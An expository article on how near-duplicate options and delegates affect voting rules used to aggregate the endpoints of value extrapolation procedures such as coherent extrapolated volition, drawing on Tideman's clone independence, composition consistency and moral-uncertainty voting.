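# Clone Independence and Near-Duplicate Endpoints in Aggregating Value Extrapolations

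## What are the endpoints of value extrapolation, and why do duplicates arise?

Value extrapolation works out what a person or group would value after idealized reflection, with more knowledge and clearer thought than they have now. The idea comes from moral philosophy, and in this century writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have proposed using it to choose goals for a very powerful AI system. Each execution of the procedure is a run, and the value system at which a run stops is its endpoint. Different runs may stop at different endpoints, so reaching a single decision requires an aggregation rule, such as a vote or a negotiation. The result can depend on how many near-duplicates of a value system or plan the rule is given, even though that number seems irrelevant.

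A version of this problem occurs in elections, where two similar candidates can reduce each other's chances of winning. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, proposed that, roughly, an election should have the same result whether or not copies of a candidate also stand. This criterion applies only partly to value extrapolation, because an endpoint can be a voter as well as a candidate.

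### From requests to extrapolated volition

The simplest extrapolation corrects one false belief. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagined a man named Fred who wants a diamond that is in one of two closed boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Giving him what he asked for would not get him the diamond. Yudkowsky held that in one sense Fred already wants box B, and called this sense "volition". To find a volition, one takes a model of Fred, changes something in it (here a single belief) and works out what the changed Fred would choose.

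*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, by Luke Muehlhauser and the pseudonymous crazy88, traces the idea to the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 considered equating a man's good with what he would desire if he foresaw all the consequences of his possible actions. John Rawls, John Harsanyi and Peter Railton later gave their own versions. On Railton's account, a person's good is what a fully informed and error-free version of that person would want the actual person to want. Most such theories try to define what value is, so they must give a clear answer in every case. Muehlhauser and crazy88 see the AI proposal as having a more modest purpose, which is to learn someone's values accurately enough to act on them.

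Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), is the best known of these procedures, and it covers all of humankind. It asks what people would wish for if they knew more, thought faster, had become more like the people they wish they were, and had done this growing up together. The last condition matters because people form their values by talking and living with others, so extrapolating each person in isolation would get those values wrong. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement, lists three ways to extrapolate an individual, which are adding factual knowledge, considering more arguments, and increasing self-knowledge along with some self-control. For example, someone who wants to outlaw green shoes, and sincerely believes the motive is kindness, might drop the demand after seeing a printout of their own bitterness towards people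 who wear them.

The word "coherent" refers to the step from many volitions to one decision. An AI system following CEV would act where extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they do not. In Arbital's illustration, nearly everyone would still want protection from an AI that turns people into paperclips, but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, so the system should provide that protection and leave the choice of toppings alone. Yudkowsky explicitly distinguished this kind of agreement from a majority vote, since a weak and confused preference among 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10%. He said that the number of people who agree, and how strongly and consistently they do, should matter, but he gave no formula for combining these quantities. In a note he kept in the published essay, he moved even these rules out of the core of the proposal, so that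 humanity's extrapolated volition could replace them. CEV therefore leaves open which aggregation rule to use, and so how to treat duplicates.

### Why one procedure can have many endpoints

Fred's diamond has a single correct location, and any competent run of the extrapolation will find it. Yudkowsky then gave Fred the harder task of saying what the code of a benevolent AI should look like. Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, so an extrapolation has to take him through years of learning, including moral questions he does not yet know how to ask. Yudkowsky expected that versions of Fred in parallel histories that diverge through chance events ("Everett branches") would write different AIs. He called this kind of variation "spread". A person's volition has spread when its content is random or too hard to predict, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow.

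Besides chance, the starting point also affects the endpoint, even within a single life. The philosopher David Sobel raised this in 1994 as the "too many voices" objection, which Muehlhauser and crazy88 apply to CEV. A person's outlook at twenty differs from their outlook at fifty, so idealizing each may yield two advisers who disagree. The obvious replies all have problems. Treating one age as authoritative looks arbitrary, and combining the advisers requires some way to weigh their wishes against each other. The claim that all the advisers will agree is substantial and needs its own defence.

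The order in which a person encounters arguments can also matter. Someone who studies the case against animal suffering first and the case for preserving wild nature second may come to see predation as a harm to reduce. With the order reversed, the same person may see predation as part of what deserves protection, and interpret the case against suffering in that light. Both versions of the person end up having read the same arguments, so more information might not bring them to agree, though it could. No one has carried out a full extrapolation of even one person, so we don't know how far such differences would survive long reflection.

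Finally, the designers have to choose a definition of the procedure, and different reasonable definitions may lead to different results. Yudkowsky allowed that these definitions might lead to several self-consistent final states or all reach "essentially the same endpoint", and he was relaxed about which. He joked about rolling thirteen dice to set the program's random seeds, the numbers a computer uses to generate its random choices, and then auctioning the dice as the ones that decided humanity's fate. In his essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, he described the aim as superposing the possible "reflective equilibria" of the human species, the states in which people's principles and judgments have settled into agreement, and acting on whatever has the most coherent support among them. That description presupposes many endpoints and some way of measuring their support.

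Several recent papers doubt that the runs have anything to converge on. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025) criticizes CEV for assuming that a coherent set of values lies beneath people's messy preferences. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to a coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026), a paper on aligning AI with human aspirations, objects that CEV provides no standard of correctness until someone has solved the whole extrapolation problem, and proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and lawfulness that no extrapolated wish may override. If these doubts are right, counting endpoints matters more, because duplicates can change a decision only when some endpoints disagree. If every run stopped at the same value system, any sensible rule would select it, however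 often it appeared.

### How duplicates get onto the list

Some duplicates arise because many runs converge on nearly the same endpoint. In Yudkowsky's example, a person is unsure whether to live in Detroit or Salt Lake City, but would predictably move to Australia if they were nicer. Runs that start out leaning towards Detroit and runs that start out leaning towards Salt Lake City then all end in Australia, so a list with one line per run includes Australia many times.

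Other duplicates come from how analysts describe a value system. Suppose a value system ranks outcomes by the total well-being they contain. One analyst could enter it once, while another could enter it three times, as variants that discount the well-being of future people at 0%, 0.001% and 0.002% a year. Both analysts are studying the same person and have the same results from the procedure, but they record them differently.

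The distinction between the two sources matters because repeated arrival at an endpoint might be evidence that the endpoint is robust, or merely that the runs share a flaw, while a longer list of variants is evidence only about whoever wrote the list. In practice, the two sources can be hard to separate. If sixty runs stop at value systems that differ only in the fifth decimal place of some weighting, one observer will report a single endpoint reached sixty times, and another will report sixty endpoints. Both are describing the same results at different levels of detail. A "family" is a group of endpoints that are the same or nearly the same, so the term covers either description.

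### Options and delegates

An endpoint can enter the final decision as an option, meaning anything the aggregation rule can choose, such as a plan, a policy, or a whole value system. Yudkowsky treats endpoints this way when he imagines a CEV checking whether one of the possible final states stands out as best. The endpoints are then the candidates, and extrapolated human opinion is the standard for judging them.

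An endpoint can also enter the aggregation as a delegate, a voter or bargainer with preferences about the options. Muehlhauser and crazy88 propose this for a single person. Their procedure simulates many versions of the person, extrapolated from various starting times and along different paths, and seats some of them in a parliament, where they vote and make trades. The design comes from the moral parliament of Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, where each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability. Such a parliament answers Sobel's objection by giving the many voices a way to reach one decision, but it also makes the outcome depend on who gets a seat. Muehlhauser and crazy88 note that if most of the lives open to a person would drive that person insane, seating versions at random could let the insane versions control the vote. Removing duplicates from the list of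 plans would not fix this, because the problem is the number of delegates of one kind.

An endpoint can be both a candidate and a voter, as when a hundred endpoints vote on which of them to adopt. Duplicating an endpoint then adds both a candidate and a supporter, and the two additions can have quite different effects.

A ballot records one delegate's preferences among the options, here as a ranking from best to worst. A ballot's weight is how much it counts, so one ballot of weight three counts as much as three identical ballots of weight one. Credence is the degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that someone gives to a moral theory or value system. Bostrom's parliament connects credence to voting weight by making a theory's share of the delegates match its credence. When the delegates come from runs, it takes a separate argument to justify treating a value system's frequency as its credence, for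 example by giving a credence of 0.6 to one reached in 60 runs out of 100.

Tideman's criterion concerns options only. He presented it as a generalization of freedom from vote splitting, which occurs when similar options divide their support and each ends up weaker than one alone would be. The criterion also rules out teaming, in which an option gains because similar options are on the ballot. A follow-up paper, *Complete independence of clones in the ranked pairs rule* (Zavist and Tideman, 1989), summarized independence of clones as not being materially affected by "the replication of a candidate". The test compares two elections in which the same voters choose from a longer and a shorter list. It does not cover copying the voters, so a voting rule could pass it and still give victory to whichever side had copied more of its delegates.

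In a public election, twice as many people with the same opinion should have twice as many votes, because they are different people. Two runs with the same endpoint may be like two citizens who agree or like one citizen who has voted twice. Independence of clones cannot determine which comparison is right, so duplicated delegates need a separate principle. One option is split invariance, which requires that dividing one delegate's weight among identical variants leave the outcome unchanged.

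### A hundred runs

Suppose someone runs an extrapolation procedure 100 times on one person. Sixty runs stop at a value system U, under which plan u is best, and the other forty stop at a value system K, under which plan k is best. Each run supplies one delegate with a weight of one. With only u and k on the ballot, u wins by 60 to 40. The delegates have only rankings, so the example leaves out strength of preference. That strength matters in CEV, where forty delegates with strong preferences might well prevail over sixty with weak ones.

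Now change one thing at a time.

| Change | Options | Ballots |
|---|---|---|
| None | u, k | 60 put u over k; 40 put k over u |
| Two variants of u | u1, u2, k | 60 put both variants of u over k; 40 put k over both |
| Two variants of k | u, k1, k2 | 60 put u over both variants of k; 40 put both over u |
| K runs repeated | u, k | 60 put u over k; 80 put k over u |

Suppose first that u appears as two variants, u1 and u2, which differ only in whether they start on a Monday or a Tuesday. The U delegates may disagree about which day is better, but all sixty prefer both variants to k. Should the extra entry hurt u by splitting its supporters, help it by listing it twice, or make no difference?

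The same question arises when k appears as k1 and k2, except that the minority now has the longer list. If an extra entry could help K, its supporters would have a reason to keep inventing variants, and if it could hurt K, the supporters of U would have a reason to list variants of the plan they oppose.

Repeating the K runs adds forty ballots without changing the options, which turns K's 60 to 40 defeat into an 80 to 60 win. If an analyst instead relabels the original forty K delegates as two groups of twenty, K1 and K2, K has two names but no additional votes. Whether the forty new ballots should count depends partly on how they were produced. If the operator replayed the old runs with the same starting points and random seeds, they could only have ended at K again, whereas runs with new random choices might have ended at U.

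## Which voting rules ignore duplicated options?

In the previous example, sixty of the hundred delegates prefer plan u to plan k. Replacing u with a Monday variant and a Tuesday variant changes nobody's opinion of k, but it changes the winner under some voting rules. Duplicates tend to hurt their own side under plurality voting and help it under the Borda rule. Other rules elect the same side however many variants are listed, though they may pick a variant that most delegates like less than another variant of the same plan.

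### Clones on the ballot

Tideman opened his 1987 paper with a story from school. When he was twelve, he and a girl named Michelle were nominees for class treasurer. After a quick calculation, he then nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes, against 12 for Michelle and 11 for Charlotte. If each girl's supporters ranked the other girl second, Michelle would have beaten him 23 to 13 without Charlotte in the race.

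In that case Michelle and Charlotte form a clone set. This is a group of two or more options, though not the whole list, such that no voter ranks an outside option between two members or level with one of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if it meets two conditions whenever one member of a clone set leaves the ballot:

1. If some member of the set won before, some member wins afterwards, and if none won before, none wins afterwards.
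2. Every option outside the set wins afterwards if and only if it won before.

The class election violates both conditions because, if Charlotte had withdrawn, the other member of the pair would have won and Tideman would have lost.

The definition refers only to ballots, not to what the options contain. Suppose the hundred delegates also consider a plan m that all of them put last. Then u and k are clones, even though they are the two plans the delegates disagree about. This is harmless, because it implies only that removing u or k must not make m win. Zavist and Tideman justified the name "clones" by picturing voters placing candidates in a space of attributes, where no voter can rank an outsider between two candidates at the same point. Candidates at different points can also be clones, if no voter happens to rank an outsider between them. A single delegate can break up a clone set by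 ranking k between two nearly identical variants of u, a problem discussed later under approximate clones.

Independence of clones is much weaker than independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which no losing option, clone or not, can affect which option wins. Zavist and Tideman described their criterion as a weakening of this kind of consistency, which no practical voting rule can achieve because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A.

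### Vote splitting and teaming

Under plurality voting, each ballot counts only for its top option. Suppose 35 of the 60 U delegates prefer the Monday variant u1 and 25 prefer the Tuesday variant u2. The totals are 40 for k, 35 for u1 and 25 for u2, so k wins even though 60 delegates prefer either variant of u to k.

The same thing may have happened in the 1934 race for governor of Oregon, which *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* (Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues, 2025) describes. The Democrat, Charles Martin, won with 116,677 votes. Peter Zimmerman, who ran as an independent after losing the Republican primary, received 95,519, and the Republican nominee, Joe Dunne, received 86,923. Voters marked only one name, so we don't know whether Zimmerman and Dunne were clones in the strict sense.

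A duplicate doesn't change the plurality winner when everyone agrees which variant is worse. If all sixty U delegates had preferred u1, it would have kept sixty votes and won. Goto (2026), in *Characterizing the Plurality Rule via Clone Invariance*, proved that plurality is the only rule that ignores a clone every voter ranks just below the original while also meeting three standard conditions: it treats all voters alike, it treats all options alike, and when two separate groups of voters have winners in common, it chooses exactly those winners for the combined group.

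Instant runoff, which Tideman calls the alternative vote, fixes vote splitting by transferring votes. Delegates rank all the options, and if no option is ranked first on a majority of ballots, the rule eliminates the option with the fewest first places. Each ballot for the eliminated option moves to the next remaining option in that ballot's ranking. In the example, u2 is eliminated with 25 first places, all its ballots move to u1, and u1 beats k by 60 to 40.

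The repair works for any clone set. When a clone is eliminated, its ballots pass to another member of the set if one remains, because no ballot ranks an outsider between them. Once only one member is left, it and the other options hold the same ballots they would have held if it had been the only clone to stand. The count then proceeds as it would for the shorter list, so the extra clones cannot affect which side wins.

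The Borda rule gives an option one point for every option ranked below it on each ballot. With only u and k on the list, u wins by 60 points to 40. Now split the minority's plan into k1 and k2, and suppose that every delegate ranks k2 immediately below k1:

| Option | Points from 60 U ballots | Points from 40 K ballots | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| k1 | 60 | 80 | 140 |
| k2 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

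The minority's plan now wins by teaming. No delegate thinks better of it than before, and k2 has done nothing except lie below k1.

Teaming requires broad agreement about which copy is worse. In this example, k1 overtakes u only if more than eighty of the hundred delegates rank k1 above k2. If they divided evenly, each variant of k would score 90 and u would still win with 120. This requirement offers little protection when the K side writes the list, because it can add a variant that everyone finds inferior, such as one with a pointless delay.

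Changing how many points each position earns does not solve the problem. Goto considered all rules that award a fixed number of points for each position, and assumed that the same fraction of voters in each like-minded group ranks the original above its clone. If that fraction is some but not all, and the ballot has four or more options, the only such rule under which adding a clone never changes the choice among the original options is one that declares every election a tie. The next section covers defenses of the Borda rule and a proposed repair.

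### Comparing options two at a time

Another approach is to compare every pair of options and see which one more delegates prefer. If one option beats all the others, it is the natural choice. The choice is harder when majorities form a cycle, as they do if 40 delegates rank three plans in the order a, b, c, 35 rank them b, c, a, and 25 rank them c, a, b.

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
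| a beats b | 65 to 35 | 30 |
| b beats c | 75 to 25 | 50 |
| c beats a | 60 to 40 | 20 |

No two of these plans are clones. Whichever plan a rule chooses, a majority prefers one of the others, and removing the third plan leaves only those two. If a wins, for example, removing the losing plan b leaves c ahead of a by 60 to 40. A rule that follows the majority when only two options remain must then change its winner, so it cannot satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives.

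Minimax, ranked pairs and the Schulze method are three ways to settle such a cycle. All three choose a here.

Minimax selects the option whose worst defeat is smallest. The worst defeats are by 20 for a, 30 for b and 50 for c, so a wins.

Ranked pairs, which Tideman proposed in 1987, goes through the contests from the largest margin to the smallest and keeps each result that doesn't contradict those already kept. In the example, it keeps b over c and then a over b. Together these put a above c, so it discards c over a, and the final order is a, b, c.

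The Schulze method compares chains of victories, called paths. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze 2018) defines the strength of a path as the strength of its weakest link. Under the method, one option ranks above another if its strongest path to the other is stronger than the strongest path back. The direct path from a to b has strength 30. The path back runs through c and has strength 20, because c beats a by only 20. The strongest path from a to c runs through b and has strength 30, against 20 in the other direction. So a ranks above both b and c.

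Three variants now replace a, and their order rotates from ballot to ballot. The order is a1, a2, a3 on 34 ballots; a2, a3, a1 on 33; and a3, a1, a2 on the other 33. Each variant still beats b by 30 and loses to c by 20, but there are also three new contests among the variants.

| Contest | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| a1 beats a2 | 67 to 33 | 34 |
| a2 beats a3 | 67 to 33 | 34 |
| a3 beats a1 | 66 to 34 | 32 |

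Minimax now chooses b. b's worst defeat is still by 30, while each of the three variants of the same plan loses to another variant by more. Variant a1 loses to a3 by 32, and the other two each lose by 34.

Ranked pairs keeps b over c, a1 over a2 and a2 over a3. It discards a3 over a1, which would complete a cycle, then keeps the victories of all three variants over b. The final order is a1, a2, a3, b, c. Discarding a3 over a1 affects the order within the family but not the position of b.

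The Schulze method also chooses a1. The strongest path from a1 to a2 has strength 34 and the strongest path back has strength 32, and the same numbers apply to a3. a1 has the same 30 to 20 advantage over b and c that a had alone. A detour through a2 doesn't strengthen the path from a1 to b, because both variants beat b by the same margin.

Minimax fails clone independence only when there are at least three clones. Tideman showed that with only two, at least one does not lose to the other, so its worst defeat is the same as it would be without the other. He considered harmful cycles among clones so unlikely that most electorates might reasonably accept the risk in return for a simpler rule. Schulze reports that his method and minimax agreed almost 99% of the time in random simulations.

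Calculations in *Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) support Tideman's view of the odds. In a million trials with twenty clones, random rankings by five voters only once left every clone with a single vote in its worst contest, which is the lowest minimax score above zero. With seven voters, this never happened. But this is the most extreme form of damage, and a milder cycle was enough in the example above. Random rankings are also a poor guide when the list's author can guess how the delegates will rank the variants.

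### Ties

Ties can undo a rule's independence of clones. If k ties with one variant of u, a fair draw gives each side a one-half chance of winning. With three variants of u in the tie, a fair draw among the four options gives u's side a three-quarters chance. Tideman proposed drawing a voter at random instead and choosing the tied option that voter ranks highest. The number of variants then doesn't affect either side's chance, because a voter who favours u's side will pick it however many variants it has.

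Ranked pairs has a subtler problem, because the order in which it considers contests with equal margins can change the winner. Tideman conjectured in 1987 that the rule was still independent of clones, but in 1989 Zavist and Tideman found a counterexample. It has nine voters and seven candidates, one of whom, b′, is a clone of another, and ten contests tie at a margin of three. With b′ on the ballot, candidate a wins under some order of considering the tied contests, but once b′ withdraws, a wins under none.

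Their repair orders tied contests by one voter's ranking. The rule sorts them by the position of the higher of the two options on that ballot, and then by the position of the lower. The same ballot decides contests in which neither option has a majority. An outsider can then no longer end up between clones in the final order, and the rule is independent of clones in every case. The repair requires choosing a tie-breaker, either at random or by giving one delegate a privilege the others lack.

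### Marks and lotteries

Approval voting lets each delegate approve any number of options, and the option with the most approvals wins. If all sixty U delegates approve both u1 and u2, each gets sixty approvals and the duplicate doesn't affect the result. Tideman called options "perfect clones" if they are so alike that every voter would rank them equally, and adding such clones doesn't cause problems for approval voting. But if each U delegate approves only a favourite, the totals are 35, 25 and 40, and k wins, as it does under plurality.

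Score voting, in which delegates give each option a mark and the highest total wins, has the same weakness. Suppose every delegate gives 10 to the plan they prefer and 0 to the other, on a scale from 0 to 10, so u beats k by 600 to 400. After the split, each U delegate might give 10 to their favourite variant and only 1 to the other. Then u1 gets 375, u2 gets 285 and k wins. Adding a clone can also help the original plan. If U delegates reserve 0 for the worst plan on the list, adding an awful k2 may lead them to raise k1 from 0 to 4, which takes k1 to 640 points, past u's 600. Giving all clones equal marks prevents both errors, provided the marks for other options stay the same, but the rule doesn't require delegates to mark clones equally.

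Other rules use chance. Random ballot draws one ballot at random and chooses its top option. The U side has a 60% chance of winning whether it has one variant or ten. Extra ballots would change that chance, which the discussion of duplicated delegates covers.

Maximal lotteries use chance only where majorities conflict. They are defined by a game in which two players each name an option, and the player whose option a majority prefers wins points equal to the margin. A maximal lottery is a random way of choosing that cannot lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, note that an option that beats every other gets probability 1, so u is certain to win against k in the original example. On the three-plan cycle, the lottery gives a 50%, b 20% and c 30%. After a splits into its three variants, b and c keep exactly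 these chances, and the variants get 17%, 16% and 17%, which add up to a's original 50%.

Someone choosing humanity's long-term values might reject any lottery, but Brandl and colleagues point out that the probabilities can also stand for shares of something divisible, such as a budget. Duplicating a plan would then not enlarge its side's share.

### Cloning on purpose

Tideman's classmates had few similar candidates available, but nearly identical plans take little effort to produce. Elkind and colleagues mention software agents that vote on a joint plan and can easily generate minor variations of it. Berker and colleagues cite drafts of an organization's principles and public rankings of language models, where a developer can enter a second, slightly different version of a model. Whoever writes up the endpoints of an extrapolation could likewise add near-duplicates to a list of value systems.

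Elkind and colleagues worked out which options a manipulator could turn into winners by cloning, counting a tie for first place as a win. Under plurality, the manipulator clones the rivals to split their votes. If each U delegate chose between u1 and u2 by tossing a coin, k would win about 99% of the time. With enough variants of every stronger plan, even a plan with a single supporter can tie for first with a probability as close to 100% as the manipulator likes. The probability can't reach 100%, because the voters might all choose the same variant.

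Veto is more vulnerable. Under this rule, the option with the fewest last places wins, so an option benefits from sharing its last places among clones. In the 60/40 example, k would normally lose because it is last on 60 ballots and u is last on only 40. If k is replaced by two variants, they share those 60 last places, so at least one variant has 30 or fewer. A variant of k therefore wins, however the delegates rank the two.

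Under the Borda rule, a manipulator can also make one option beat another by cloning a third. In another example from Elkind and colleagues, three voters rank four options a, c, b, d and one ranks them d, c, b, a. Option a wins with nine points and c has eight. Replacing b with three clones gives c sixteen points and a fifteen, however the voters order the clones, because all four voters rank c above b but only three rank a above b. Checking whether c's supporters have listed several versions of c would not detect this manipulation.

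Copeland's rule, which scores an option by the number of contests it wins minus the number it loses, is open to similar manipulation. Adding clones of b helps every option that beats b and hurts every option that b beats. With an odd number of voters, the manipulator can guarantee a win for any option in the "uncovered set". An option is in this set if no rival beats both it and everything it beats.

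Duplicating an option can also help it win when voters must choose a fixed number of favourites. Elkind and colleagues imagine a camera website where each reader votes for two models. Sixty percent prefer Sony to Nikon to Kodak, and the rest have the opposite order, so everyone votes for Nikon, which wins. If Sony enters two similar models, its supporters vote for both, and one of them wins.

The table shows how duplicates affect their own side under each rule.

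| Rule | Effect | When |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Lose | Supporters disagree about the best variant |
| Borda | Gain or lose | Gain if most voters agree which variant is worse; may lose if they disagree |
| Veto | Gain | Variants share last places |
| Copeland | Gain or lose | Depends on the contests among variants |
| Minimax | Lose | Three or more variants form a strong enough cycle |
| Approval and score | Neither, gain or lose | Neither if variants get equal marks and other marks stay the same |
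| Instant runoff | Neither | Ties need a suitable tie-break |
| Ranked pairs | Neither | Ties need the 1989 repair |
| Schulze | Neither | A draw among tied winners must not favour clones |
| Random ballot | Neither | The side's total chance stays the same |
| Maximal lotteries | Neither | The side's total chance stays the same |

### Which member of the family wins?

Independence of clones protects a family's chance of winning, but it does not determine which member wins. In the earlier example, u1 and u2 are the favourites of 35 and 25 delegates. If all forty K delegates rank k first, u2 second and u1 last, instant runoff eliminates u2 and elects u1. This meets Tideman's criterion because a variant of u still wins, even though u2 would beat u1 by 65 to 35 and k by 60 to 40.

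Composition consistency, which Gilbert Laffond, Jean Lainé and Jean-François Laslier introduced in 1996, also constrains which member of a clone set wins. The test first merges each clone set into a single entry and applies the rule to the shorter list. It then applies the same rule to the members of the winning entry, using everyone's ballots. A composition-consistent rule gives the same result in these two stages as in a single vote on the full list, for every way of grouping the clones. Berker and colleagues proved that every such rule is independent of clones, though some rules that are independent of clones are not composition-consistent.

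Instant runoff can elect a candidate even when most voters prefer its clone. In a twelve-voter profile from Berker and colleagues, it elects a1 although nine voters prefer its clone a2. The Schulze method can fail in the same way, and so can Split Cycle, a rule from *Split Cycle* (2020) that disregards the weakest victory in each majority cycle.

The three-plan cycle shows how the Schulze method can fail. If only two variants replace a, and a1 beats a2 by 51 to 49, a1 wins when the two are considered alone. On the full list, though, a1 and a2 each have a path of strength 20 to the other through b and c. These paths are stronger than the direct margin of 2, so the variants tie for first. Under ranked pairs, the contest between a1 and a2 comes last and conflicts with no earlier result, so a1 wins alone.

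Schulze nevertheless lists composition consistency among the properties of his method. The disagreement may come from how each source treats ties. Schulze establishes the property in a part of his work that adds tie-breaking and a probabilistic model, while Berker and colleagues test the set of winners before any tie-break. In the example above, a tie-break that always followed the direct contest between a1 and a2 would give the right answer.

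Ranked pairs passes Berker and colleagues' test if one fixed voter breaks all ties, but the rule is then no longer anonymous, meaning that exchanging two voters' ballots can change the result. Among rules that use chance, Brandl and colleagues found that maximal lotteries are composition-consistent and random ballot is not. In the running example, random ballot gives u1 a 35% chance and u2 a 25% chance, but dividing the family's 60% according to all hundred ballots would give u1 21% and u2 39%.

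Berker and colleagues describe an efficient algorithm that makes any rule composition-consistent, as long as the rule treats all options alike. The algorithm builds a tree showing which clone sets lie inside others, then uses the rule to choose the best branch at each level until it reaches single options. Plurality modified this way would choose U's family by 60 to 40 and then u2 by 65 to 35.

Tideman had considered looking for clones first but found the idea unsatisfying, because a small change in the ballots can destroy a clone set and so end its special treatment. If one of the U delegates ranked k between u1 and u2, repaired plurality would no longer find a clone set, and k would win again with forty votes. Ranked pairs does not search for clones, so it has no special treatment to lose in this way.

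The case for composition consistency also depends on who should choose among the variants. The sixty U delegates favour u1 by 35 to 25, but the K delegates' votes produce a majority for u2. If everyone has to live under the chosen plan, there is good reason to count the K delegates' views. But they could rank the variants insincerely, putting the weaker version of a plan they dislike on top. Political parties that hold primaries usually leave this choice to their own supporters. Berker and colleagues note that major American parties hold primaries even for instant-runoff elections, where running several candidates would not spoil the party's chances. They suggest that this may be partly because the parties care which of their candidates wins.

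When the variants differ only in whether a plan starts on Monday or Tuesday, the choice between them matters little. But delegates can also rank options next to each other when their consequences differ greatly. In the earlier example, three value systems discount future well-being at 0%, 0.001% and 0.002% a year. They are clones if every delegate ranks them together, yet the first gives full weight to the well-being of someone living 100,000 years from now, while the last gives it about 14%. A rule can be independent of clones and still select either of these two, even if nearly all the delegates prefer the other.

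## Does ignoring duplicated options come at a price?

Under instant runoff, ranked pairs and the Schulze method, listing more variants of a plan doesn't change which side wins. But under these rules, extra support for a value system can produce a result that is worse by that system's own standards. The Borda rule avoids this problem but is sensitive to duplicates, as is every rule that awards fixed points for positions in a ranking. A few rules avoid both problems but have other drawbacks.

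The philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord raised the issue in 2020 while asking how to act under moral uncertainty, when we are unsure which moral theory is right. They treat each theory as a voter whose ballot is weighted by the credence someone gives that theory. They begin with theories that rank options without measuring how much better one is than another. Unlike the list of voters in an election, credences shift whenever someone meets a good argument, so a rule for moral uncertainty has to respond sensibly when the weights change. In their view, ranked pairs and the Schulze method do not.

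### When more support makes the result worse

Their requirement adapts the twin condition from voting theory. Under this condition, if a new voter has exactly the same preferences as an existing voter, adding the new voter's ballot must not make the outcome worse according to those preferences.

Updating Consistency applies the same condition to credences. Suppose a theory and the decision rule both rank option A above option B. If credence in that theory rises, and credence in all the others falls in proportion, the rule must still rank A above B. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord argue that when theories only rank options, the decision should depend on how high each theory ranks an option and how much credence the theory has. It would be perverse if more credence in a theory counted against the options it favours.

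Their main example, Tactical Decisions, concerns a commander named Jane who must take aid to a town through enemy territory. She has four options:

- A: bomb a hospital as a distraction. This kills ten civilians, and all 100 of her soldiers and all 100 enemy soldiers survive.
- B: bomb an ammunition factory. This kills ten engineers, and 90 soldiers survive on each side.
- C: make no attack beforehand. On each side, 75 soldiers survive.
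- D: arm her soldiers heavily. Of her own soldiers 95 survive, and no enemy soldiers do.

Jane divides her credence among five theories. She then hears new arguments for T5, and her credence in it rises from 1/16 to 5/20. The ratios among her credences in the other four stay the same.

| Theory | Before | After | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1: minimize deaths | 5/16 | 5/20 | A, B, C, D |
| T2: enemy soldiers' deaths don't count | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, B, C |
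| T3: as T2, but killing as a means is mildly worse | 3/16 | 3/20 | D, A, C, B |
| T4: never kill civilians as a means | 4/16 | 4/20 | B, C, D, A |
| T5: never kill civilians or engineers as a means | 1/16 | 5/20 | C, D, B, A |

The pairwise contests change as follows.

| Contest | Before, in sixteenths | After, in twentieths |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | A by 6 | A by 2 |
| A against C | A by 6 | A by 2 |
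| A against D | D by 6 | D by 10 |
| B against C | B by 8 | B by 4 |
| B against D | B by 2 | D by 2 |
| C against D | C by 4 | C by 8 |

Before the change, minimax chooses D, whose worst defeat is by only 4. The Schulze method also chooses D, and ranked pairs gives the order D, A, B, C. After the change, ranked pairs keeps D over A, then C over D, then B over C, which gives the order B, C, D, A. Minimax and Schulze also choose B. T5 ranks D above B, so the new arguments for T5 have made the result worse by T5's standards.

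With the extra credence, D now beats B head to head. But T5 ranks C above D, so the same credence raises the margin by which D loses to C from 25% to 40% of the total weight. Because of this larger defeat, D is no longer the overall winner, and B benefits because it beats C.

The same thing can happen to an endpoint of value extrapolation if each run supplies one delegate. Suppose fifteen runs stop at T1 to T4 in the proportions above, and the number that stop at T5 varies. Minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze then all give the same result.

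| Runs that stop at T5 | Winner | Position in T5's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D | Second |
| 2 | B and D tie | Third and second |
| 3 to 5 | B | Third |
| 6 | B and C tie | Third and first |
| 7 or more | C | First |

With a second run at T5, D no longer wins outright, and with a third, B wins. Someone who favoured T5 and had five such runs would get a better result by deleting four of them.

The problem extends beyond these three rules. A Condorcet rule elects the option that beats every other in pairwise contests, whenever such an option exists. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, every Condorcet rule violates the twin condition for some set of ballots. The theorem doesn't establish how often violations occur, and they require a majority cycle. If one plan beats all others before the supported theory gains weight and a different plan does so afterwards,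 the theory must rank the new winner higher, because only its added weight could have reversed the contest between the two.

Instant runoff is not a Condorcet rule, but even with only three options, adding ballots can give the voters who cast them a worse result. Suppose 25 delegates rank the plans a, b, c, another 30 rank them b, c, a, and 45 rank c first. Plan a is eliminated first, and b beats c by 55 to 45. Now suppose ten more runs arrive at the first value system and also rank the plans a, b, c. Plan b is eliminated first, its 30 ballots move to c, and c beats a by 75 to 35, so the extra runs have changed the winner from their second choice to their last.

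### The Borda rule and the size of an option

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord recommend a Borda rule weighted by credence. For each theory, an option's score is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The rule multiplies each score by the credence in that theory, adds up the results and chooses the option with the highest total.

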